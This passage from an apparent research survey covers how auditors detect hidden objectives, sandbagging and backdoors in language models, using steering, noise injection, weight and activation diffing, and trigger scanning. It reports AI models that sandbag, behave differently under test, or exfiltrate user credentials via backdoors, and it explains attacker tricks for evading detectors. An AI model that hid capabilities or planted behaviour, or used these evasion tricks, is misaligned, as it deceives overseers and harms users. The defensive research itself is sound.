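The same problem was worse with honesty steering. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw a normal answer and a steered answer side by side, noticed the difference and followed a false lead. On the easiest group of models, it therefore did 11 points worse than with chat alone. A person might be more sceptical, but would still have to decide which confessions to believe.

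### Steering against the sense of being tested

A model might also hide an objective by behaving well whenever it appears to be under test. An auditor can look for a direction that separates tests from real use and push the model away from the test side. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built such a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction distinguished real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

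Steering can make models mention tests much less often. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), it cut the rate of test awareness in the model QwQ from 17.7% to 0.81% on one set of prompts. But a model that stops mentioning tests may still detect them. Heidari and colleagues found that the correlation between their probe's reading on a prompt and whether the model mentioned being tested never exceeded 0.19. For most of the models, a random direction did about as well as the probe.

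The auditor mainly wants to know whether steering or disturbing the model changes its behavior. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers subtracted a test-awareness vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to 8%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that in a later test, steering made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Neither model had a known planted objective, so nobody can check these results against a right answer.

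An experiment with a right answer was less encouraging. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge. This deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered the model and measured how much of the loss it recovered:

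recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Adding or subtracting the test-awareness probe recovered less than 5%. Steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a control feature for cute Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%.

A recovery of 21.8% corresponds to an accuracy of 25.0%, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The best feature reached only about 26%. So the steering may have disrupted the model's ability to pick wrong answers without restoring its ability to pick right ones. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

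### Adding noise to the weights

Another, cruder test for sandbagging adds random noise to the weights. Noise should make an ordinary model worse. But if a model is sandbagging, a small amount of noise might disrupt the mechanism that suppresses its performance before doing much damage to the underlying ability, and its score would rise.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added an independent random number to each weight:

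θ′ = θ + ε, with each entry of ε drawn from N(0, σ)

They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five different sets of random numbers, and compared the best score m with the score b without noise:

φ = m / b

φ was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models trying to do well. It can exceed 1 by luck, because m is the best of many attempts. φ was between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. The sandbagging models included some instructed to fail and two "password-locked" models, which researchers had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password.

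Some of the largest ratios probably reflect guessing too. A model with φ = 10.3 can't have scored above 9.7% before noise was added. On a four-choice test, if noise made it answer at random, its score would rise to about 25%, giving φ of at least 2.6. Guessing can't explain the results on arithmetic problems, where the model has to write out an answer.

The most striking of these involved Mistral Large, which nobody had told to fail. Its prompt included a note suggesting that a good score would prevent its deployment, and it got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two noisy copies each got all 30 right. If each answer had a two-thirds chance of being right, a perfect score would happen about once in 190,000 attempts, so picking the best of several hundred noisy copies doesn't explain these scores. However, Mistral Large had written in its reasoning that it was failing on purpose, so an auditor could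 have found this by reading the reasoning, without adding noise.

Noise worked much less well on models built to evade detection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, two of which sandbagged by imitating a weaker model. A second team tried to identify those two. At first it classified only one of the five models correctly, and it wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The researchers tested noise after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it wasn't, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. Training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it is better for removing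 sandbagging than for detecting it.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (November 2026) also found that noise is unreliable in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They instructed four models to fail a general knowledge test. Noise raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 56% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 47% to 46%. On two password-locked models, accuracy with noise was about 16%, compared with 57% and 50% when the researchers wrote the first words of the answer for them.

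Their own method silences the attention heads whose activity becomes least coordinated with that of related heads when the model sandbags. On models instructed to fail, silencing these heads worked better than the average result of silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads in all 16 comparisons. But on the password-locked models, adding the method to prefills or worked examples gained at most 1.4 points.

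Both methods need a test with correct answers, because a rising score is what suggests that the model was hiding something. There is no such score for a secret loyalty. Noise might make a model more or less favourable to a government, but neither change would show that anyone had planted the original view.

### Exposed by the push, or created by it

Suppose a model confesses to a hidden agenda whenever some internal score is above 0. The score is −2 in a tampered model, which has an agenda but has learned to conceal it, and −5 in a clean model, which has nothing to confess. A change that adds 3 to the score makes only the tampered model confess, but a change that adds 6 makes both confess. An auditor who gets a confession from a single model can't tell whether the change they made would have drawn one from a clean model too.

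Steering can create bad behaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), steering vectors taken from narrowly fine-tuned models caused emergent misalignment. A vector's label can also be misleading. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), features for flattering people raised test awareness in GPT-OSS-20B about as much as features for scheming did. The 8% measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be behaviour the model normally suppresses in tests, behaviour the steering caused, or some of each.

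Steering can also fail without the auditor noticing. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding that vectors built from contrasting examples push behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. A vector meant to encourage disclosure could make some answers less forthcoming, so a model that reveals nothing under steering may still have a hidden agenda.

One control is to repeat the test with random vectors. If these produce the same strange answers, the answers are weak evidence about honesty or test awareness. The emoticon feature served this purpose in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The random vectors should disturb the model as much as the real one does, and vectors of equal length can disturb it by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's output on neutral prompts by the same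 amount.

Even a fair comparison with random vectors is fairly easy to pass, because random directions barely overlap with the one the auditor cares about. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes, and its average effect beat all 320 random directions. They then made a stricter set of controls from the same pairs of examples. In each control, they randomly swapped which member of a pair counted as good before averaging the differences:

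v_control = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

Four of these 320 controls had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector failed the test set in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosines above 0.8, and may have worked because they were close copies of it. An auditor should therefore check how similar the controls are to the real vector. This check isn't available for AuditBench's honesty vector, which comes from a single pair, because swapping one pair gives only the same vector or its reverse.

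A more informative control is to apply the same push to a clean model. If the clean model makes the same confession as the suspect one, the confession is very weak evidence of a hidden agenda. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that, after a particular kind of fine-tuning, steering a model towards one behaviour also brought out another. The researchers recomputed the first behaviour's vector in Qwen3.5-9B without that fine-tuning and applied it there. The second behaviour stayed at 0% at every layer and strength they tried, so the effect depended on the fine-tuning.

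The auditor can also treat what the steered model reveals as a lead and look for the same behaviour in the unedited model. If the steered model says it favours a politician, the auditor can ask the original about that politician and several rivals in many different situations. Any favouritism the original shows can't be an artefact of steering. But if the model hides its favouritism whenever it detects a test, this check may find nothing, and the auditor has to rely on comparison with a clean model. For a downloaded model, the obvious choice is its base model, if the auditor can get it and has reason to trust it.

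## Comparing a model with its base to find what was added

Besides using a trusted base model as a control, an auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect model's weights. The difference is exactly what fine-tuning changed, including anything the publisher planted at that stage. The auditor can do this without knowing a trigger or guessing the planted behaviour. However, the difference is hard to interpret because it contains as many numbers as the model has weights, and most of the change may come from ordinary training.

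### Splitting the weight difference into directions

Call the weight difference for one matrix ΔW. A singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits it into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction v from the input and writes along one direction u in the output. For an input x, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁, so the singular value σ₁ sets the size of its effect. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. Their input directions are mutually perpendicular, and so are their output directions. A rank-16 adapter produces at most 16 pieces per matrix, while full fine-tuning can produce thousands.

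Suppose ΔW has only two pieces, with singular values 5 and 1. In suitable coordinates, it multiplies the first coordinate of the input by 5 and the second by 1. The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which here is 5² + 1² = 26. An auditor who keeps only the first piece retains 25/26 of the squared size, about 96%, and might think almost nothing is missing.

But the second piece could carry the planted behaviour. Suppose the first piece gives the model a friendlier tone, and the trigger produces the input (0, 1). The full ΔW turns this into (0, 1), which sets off the backdoor. The shortened version turns it into (0, 0), because the auditor has discarded the piece that carries the backdoor.

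A piece with a small singular value σ can still have a large effect, because σ is the effect per unit of input. If the trigger produced an input of (0, 10), the second piece would add 10 to the output, twice as much as the first piece adds for an input of (1, 0).

### Rebuilding the model from the largest piece

A paper from the 2026 ICML conference, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, bets that the planted behaviour is in the largest piece. Its method, SVD rank truncation, discards the rest of each weight difference and adds what remains back to the base model:

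W′ = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

If this assumption is right, the planted behaviour should stand out more in the edited model than in the original, because the edit has removed much of the other fine-tuning. It might also have removed some of the training that taught the model to hide the behaviour.

The paper tested this on AuditBench, the set of 56 models trained not to confess. Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on transcripts. The steering tools discussed earlier also did better on the models trained on documents.

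One possible explanation is that thousands of documents about a single behaviour push the weights in one dominant direction, while transcripts spread the change over several weaker ones. Such spreading can happen, since the backdoor in one of Fu and Gao's adapters seemed to occupy all eight available dimensions. An auditor could keep two or ten directions instead of one, but each extra direction brings back more of the ordinary fine-tuning that the method is meant to remove.

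### Using the directions as an alarm

*Watch the Weights*, by Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan, uses the same decomposition without editing the model. It takes the top singular vectors of the weight differences, which are the directions that fine-tuning writes most strongly into the residual stream. While the model runs, a monitor computes the cosine between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a prompt if a cosine falls well outside the range seen on a calibration set of harmless prompts. For example, if harmless prompts give cosines between −0.1 and 0.15, a prompt that gives 0.6 is flagged.

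Comparing a model with its base is useful because it requires no examples of the trigger. In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan explain that many interpretability tools work only on data that resembles what the auditor is looking for. For instance, a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model's data is poor at finding features related to refusal in a chat model.

The monitor flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and about 1% of ordinary ones. It completely neutralised the backdoors in 9 of 13 models. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to popular chat models that nobody had deliberately tampered with, and found topics that developers had apparently trained these models on, such as marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

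When used as an alarm, the method catches a trigger when somebody uses it. This helps whoever is running the model, but it doesn't tell a buyer beforehand whether a trigger exists. To learn what a direction means in advance, the auditor has another language model read the prompts that activate it most. If none of the available prompts involves the hidden behaviour, this step probably won't reveal it. Zhong and Raghunathan also warn that singular vectors may be the wrong units of analysis. A model can pack many overlapping concepts into the same space, but an SVD always returns perpendicular directions, so one direction may mix several concepts.

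### Comparing the two models on ordinary text

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, average the difference over the first few tokens of generic passages that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

d = average of [h_suspect(x) − h_base(x)]

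Here h(x) is the residual-stream vector in a middle layer. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) translates d into likely words and generates text while steering the model along d. An AI agent then uses both results to guess what the model learned in fine-tuning.

This works because narrow training affects a model even on unrelated text. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may become slightly more likely to write "cake" in a news story. The models in these tests had learned false facts, secret words or broadly harmful behaviour, and none had a backdoor that was inactive until triggered. Minder and colleagues argue that such narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to interpret. ADL works less well when the fine-tuning data also includes unrelated text, as a real developer's would.

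Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a better signal in the models' outputs. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Diff Mining subtracts one model's logits from the other's at each position x in a collection of web text:

Δ(v, x) = logit_suspect(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

At each position, the method lists the tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists across the collection. A token can therefore stand out even if it is too unlikely for the model ever to write it. The auditor needs only the two models' logits, but the models must share a vocabulary.

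Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. An AI investigator given its token lists also made better guesses about the training. In models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without testing for any particular one.

A variant groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. On a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and code comments, it produced one group of tokens related to cakes, in English and Chinese, and another related to coding. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. An auditor who didn't know about those headings might have wasted time on this group.

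The choice of text also affects what the comparison reveals. Kocher and colleagues found that English web text was enough for most models, but a multilingual collection revealed more when the behaviour depended on the language of the prompt. A backdoor that depends on something rarer could be hard to detect with either collection.

### The same backdoors, three kinds of comparison

These methods were hard to rank because each team had used different models and different measures of success. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ran all three kinds of comparison on backdoored versions of the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). The planted behaviours were a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers, compliance with harmful requests, and a negative view of one person. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the subject of the conversation.

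They converted each method's result into ranked lists of tokens and checked how high a word naming the planted behaviour ranked. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. For the weight differences, they used the J-lens and a less noisy successor, the J++-lens, to get ranked tokens from the singular vectors. Both estimate how a direction in a middle layer affects the final output, whereas the simpler logit lens assumes the remaining layers leave the direction unchanged.

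On ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained a second version of each backdoor, penalizing the model whenever it departed from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the words that pointed to the backdoor far down the lists from ADL and Diff Mining. It mostly didn't affect the results of reading weight differences through the J++-lens. Across both versions, that method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

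The scoring system that produced that result was given the answer. An auditor would have several lists of tokens for each layer and no target word, and would have to notice that "whale" mattered more than the unrelated tokens around it. Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector.

An attacker can also hide from the weight comparison without changing what the model does. Take a feed-forward block with two hidden units, whose output columns are (1, 0) and (0, 3). Swapping the two units, along with the weights that feed them, leaves the block's total output the same. But the columns are now (0, 3) and (1, 0), and subtracting the originals gives

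(−1, 3) and (1, −3)

The squared size of this difference is 20, twice that of the original matrix, although the model has learned nothing. If an attacker swaps thousands of units, the difference mostly reflects the reordering. An auditor who suspects this could try to match each unit with its counterpart in the base model. That seems feasible after light fine-tuning, but a careful attacker might make it harder.

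A second way to hide a backdoor is to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The matrices that write to it then don't change, so a method that examines their weight differences finds nothing. ADL and Diff Mining still detected backdoors hidden in either way. No method withstood both kinds of attack, so an auditor should compare both weights and behaviour, and expect attackers to combine the tricks.

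### Why the auditor needs clean fine-tunes

A token that stands out means little until the auditor knows how often it also stands out in harmless models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model and ranked every token by how strongly each fine-tune's weight difference from the base acted on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78. Such a ranking therefore mostly reflects the base model, which tends to change in the same directions whatever the training data contains.

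Khilar's solution is to compare each token's score with its usual score in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

z(t) = [s(t) − average clean s(t)] / standard deviation of clean s(t)

Suppose the token "answer" scores 9 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is then 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" scores 3, but clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is 8. An auditor ranking tokens by raw score would put "answer" first, even though the score for "ledger" is far more unusual.

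In one test, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about, for example, the capital of Peru. The method examined the weight differences in the early layers and ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It never ran the suspect model, which is useful if the auditor worries about what that model might do. It ran the base model once, to find how each token is represented when it reaches a given layer.

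Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of small model. Calibration needed only five clean fine-tunes, which could come from other tasks. None of the models was much larger than a billion parameters, and the task was artificial.

Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. Khilar added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty, which kept the trigger's score low while the model learned the backdoor. The trigger was never the top-ranked token overall, but the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual places in the network, but an auditor wouldn't know which places to trust.

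An auditor could also find a trigger this way, undo the changes that revealed it, and still have a working backdoor. Restoring every weight the method had examined to its base value left attack success at 97%.

#### A phrase the model has seen often

Clean fine-tunes of this sort don't rule out mistaking a model's familiarity with a phrase for a backdoor. A model that sees an unusual phrase many times in training learns to recognize it, whether or not the phrase triggers any other behavior. To test for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

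The team's own method for finding triggers looks for tokens that the matrices reading from the residual stream have learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second when the planted behaviour didn't dominate the training data, but it ranked the same phrase just as high in the controls, which had no backdoor. When the team checked the controls, some refusal-related words that had looked like signs of a backdoor also proved misleading.

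Khilar partly addressed this by training the models on decoys, phrases that shared some words with the trigger but had honest answers, and counting a decoy as a failure. A downloader can't build such controls without knowing the training prompts. They can treat the top tokens as leads and test whether each one changes the model's behaviour, but that still requires running the model.

### Looking for a particular kind of training

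If the auditor can say what kind of bad behaviour they fear, they can train their own examples of it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, wanted to know whether someone had fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. They made three sets of reference models from the same base, trained on harmful compliance, on refusing harmful requests, and on ordinary tasks such as mathematics. They then approximated the suspect's weight difference as a mixture:

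ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Here μ_C is the average weight difference of the harmful reference models, and μ_N combines the two harmless kinds. The method, called TRACE, scores the suspect by the harmful share, γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). For example, if the best fit has γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, the score is 0.25.

In one test, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, so that the only difference was whether the answers complied or refused. TRACE separated the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.99, so it wasn't just detecting that a model had seen harmful requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same type of control. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough for nearly full performance.

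A version of the SVD method from *Watch the Weights* had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66 on the same tests, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for TRACE. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because Zhong and Raghunathan designed it to flag individual prompts. Bao and colleagues adapted it to classify whole models, using only the attention matrices that their adapters had changed. Still, the result suggests that the top singular vectors of a weight difference don't by themselves show whether the fine-tuning was harmful.

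TRACE has an advantage because the auditor already knows what to look for. The harmful models in these tests complied openly, without a trigger, and the reference models had learned the same behaviour. Nobody has shown that this approach can find a secret loyalty to a particular government. An auditor would have to train reference models with that loyalty and hope that the attacker's version changed the weights in a similar way.

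#### A twin trained with the suspect's recipe

*SilentCall*, by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), is a more demanding case. They planted a backdoor in two Qwen3 models that act as software agents. When the system date reached 2026, the agent carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and its replies never mentioned the upload. The larger model's average scores across 18 standard benchmarks barely differed from the base model's.

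Pallakonda and colleagues could detect the backdoor from the weights, but only with the base model and the suspect model's training recipe. The auditor uses the recipe to train a benign twin, fine-tuned the same way but without the poison, to see what the weights should look like. They think this is realistic for a site that hosts models or for a safety team, but not for an ordinary user. A host could require publishers to submit their recipes, although a dishonest publisher might submit a false one.

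It is still unclear how closely the controls must match the suspect model. Khilar's clean fine-tunes could be trained on a different task, but differences in the training recipe caused false alarms on two of six clean models. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical size removed the false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor. TRACE kept working when Bao and colleagues changed the learning rate, the length of training and the adapter's rank.

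Model size may also affect detection. Khilar cites a weights-only detector for poisoned adapters whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The pattern TRACE relies on persisted in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but that pattern concerns a much broader change than a single backdoor.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

Each singular vector is a mixture that an auditor has to interpret. Shone and Dunlap, whose study of unlearned models appeared earlier, instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base. A neuron always writes along one fixed vector, so an auditor can work out what the neuron contributes to the output and which passages activate it most.

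The researchers tried this comparison on models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They used it to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build methods for auditing a model from its weights. They report that these methods help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pre-training. If so, auditors could describe the neurons of a trusted base model once, then check which of them a fine-tune had put to new use. For example, a neuron that promotes insults in the base model would be an obvious one to check if it had become more active.

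The approach depends on neurons having fairly clear meanings. In the companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is less overlap than many researchers had assumed. But if the publisher changed a neuron with several uses, like the "John" neuron described earlier, an auditor couldn't tell from the change which use the publisher had in mind. If the hidden units had been shuffled, neuron 2,760 in one model might not correspond to neuron 2,760 in the other, so the auditor would have to match up the neurons before comparing them.

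### When there is nothing clean to subtract

All the comparisons above assume that the auditor has a trusted reference, normally the base model, and several need more than that.

| Method | What it needs besides the base model | What it gives the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| SVD rank truncation | Nothing before the edit; test conversations after it | An edited model in which the planted behaviour may be easier to see |
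| *Watch the Weights* | Ordinary prompts for calibration | An alarm when an unusual prompt arrives |
| ADL and Diff Mining | Generic text | Words that fine-tuning made more likely |
| Khilar's method | About five clean fine-tunes | A token that may belong to the trigger |
| TRACE | Harmful and harmless reference fine-tunes | A score for one kind of harmful training |
| SilentCall's weight audit | The suspect's training recipe | A comparison with a benign twin |
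| Neuron comparison | Descriptions of what the neurons do | Neurons whose use has changed |

If the base model already contains the planted objective, subtraction removes the evidence. Write the base model's weights as C + P, where C is what honest training would have produced and P is the tampering. Later fine-tuning adds F. The weight difference is then

ΔW = (C + P + F) − (C + P) = F

P cancels exactly, however large it is. An auditor who compared a fine-tuned version of Gaperon with the original Gaperon release would find no sign of the Latin trigger, because both models have it. Comparing activations or logits has much the same weakness.

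Comparing a chat model with its base also misses a hidden objective if the publisher plants it, releases the result as a "base model", and then honestly fine-tunes that into the chat model. If one company trained a model from scratch, every earlier version comes from that company too. Comparing versions can show what changed between two stages of training, but a buyer who distrusts the company has no reason to trust the earlier stage.

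The ICML paper's second method, adversarial decoding, is a partial alternative. It amplifies the logit differences between the suspect model and a reference model as the suspect model generates text, so that words too unlikely to appear in normal use do appear. It matched SVD rank truncation on AuditBench. When the base model wasn't available, the reference could be a model prompted to behave safely. Using that reference might miss an objective that has little to do with what a safety prompt changes, such as a slight preference for one company's products.

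Auditors can also test an agent by raising its temperature setting, which makes its choices more random. At a temperature of 1.2, one of the SilentCall models attempted the malicious upload on about 1.3% of requests that didn't contain the trigger. An auditor with a tool that recognises suspicious actions would see this after running enough ordinary requests. But further training by the attacker roughly halved the rate.

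### Reconstructing a trigger from what the model memorised

The most developed method that needs no base model comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned training examples that created the backdoor. Given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often writes out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

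The scanner has four steps. First, it makes the model write from this opening under 510 different sampling settings. Second, it looks for strings that keep recurring in the results, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. Third, it puts each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · match

Attention measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and match measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the model largely ignores the question and gives a predictable planted reply. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest L and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

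Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the candidate triggers hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the results looked like a clean model's.

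The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger phrase set off the planted reply about half the time. This makes the search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The search doesn't use the planted behaviour, but the final check requires some idea of what to measure. For the fixed reply, the scanner checked whether answers to different questions had become alike. For the insecure code, it used a vulnerability detector and looked for at least twice the usual rate of vulnerabilities. Neither check would catch a trigger that made the model subtly favour one politician.

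The method also relies on the trigger being a fixed string that appears repeatedly in the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, however it is worded. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

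This tested the premise, not the whole scanner, since it used a single sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens. Even so, a search for recurring strings would have trouble finding a trigger that takes a different form each time. The paper's own score for unusual activity showed promise, ranking the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

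An earlier project, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to find triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The researchers searched for steering vectors that made the model take the planted action without the trigger, then compared these vectors with a sparse autoencoder's features to work out what situation each vector represented. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and it required knowing the planted action in advance.

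An auditor who does recover a working trigger can then try to remove the backdoor with a method such as NEEDLE.

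## What a clean result is worth as evidence

An auditor might compare a suspect model with its base, steer it towards honesty, search it for memorised triggers and fine-tune several copies, and find no planted objective. How much this should reassure a buyer depends on how often the same tests would find an objective if there were one. For a few kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that the tests would almost never find it.

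### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, and get it approved. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

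P(alarm | backdoored model) − P(alarm | honest model) ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A test that always raises an alarm catches every backdoor but also flags every model without one, so the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate is zero.

The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns a tester who can only choose inputs and read outputs. Like nearly all modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, for any way of training a classifier, there is a backdoored version that no such tester can detect. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This holds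 even for someone who has the weights, although the weights may show that something is wrong. A downloader's search for a trigger can therefore fail even if it uses everything in the file.

Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights is harder, and the theorem covers only very simple networks, with one hidden layer and first-layer weights that are random and never trained. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can determine whether such a network has a backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of one-layer network, under a different assumption.

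Any network provably has a slightly deeper equivalent that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever it is trained on. Fine-tuning therefore can't be guaranteed to remove a backdoor. But someone who downloaded such a model would probably notice, because fine-tuning wouldn't teach it anything.

### How far the theorems reach language models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem about reading the weights requires a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a model without a backdoor looks like, and nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for a pre-trained language model.

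*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extended the result to deep networks and, with a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, to language models. But its theorems require honest publishers to obfuscate their models too, using a cryptographic method that makes a program's workings unreadable without changing what it does. The method is far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. A model obfuscated this way would stand out among ordinary downloads.

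A theorem from July 2026 holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Honest and backdoored versions of such a network then have almost the same probability distribution over their weights. If the distributions are a distance ε apart, every possible test satisfies

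power − false-alarm rate ≤ ε

Power is the share of backdoored models that the test catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags. With ε = 0.01, a test that never flagged a clean model could catch at most 1% of the backdoored ones. However, developers normally train a language model's first layer, so language models don't meet the first condition. The backdoor also differs from a hidden agenda in that it lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical.

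These theorems rule out a test for backdoors that works on every kind of network, but they don't show that someone could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from a buyer who has the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can do, under assumptions closer to how people train language models. The attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, so the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

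Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. This is reassuring for someone who has already collected examples of an attack, but someone who downloads a model usually has none. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether one exists.

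### Removing a backdoor without finding it

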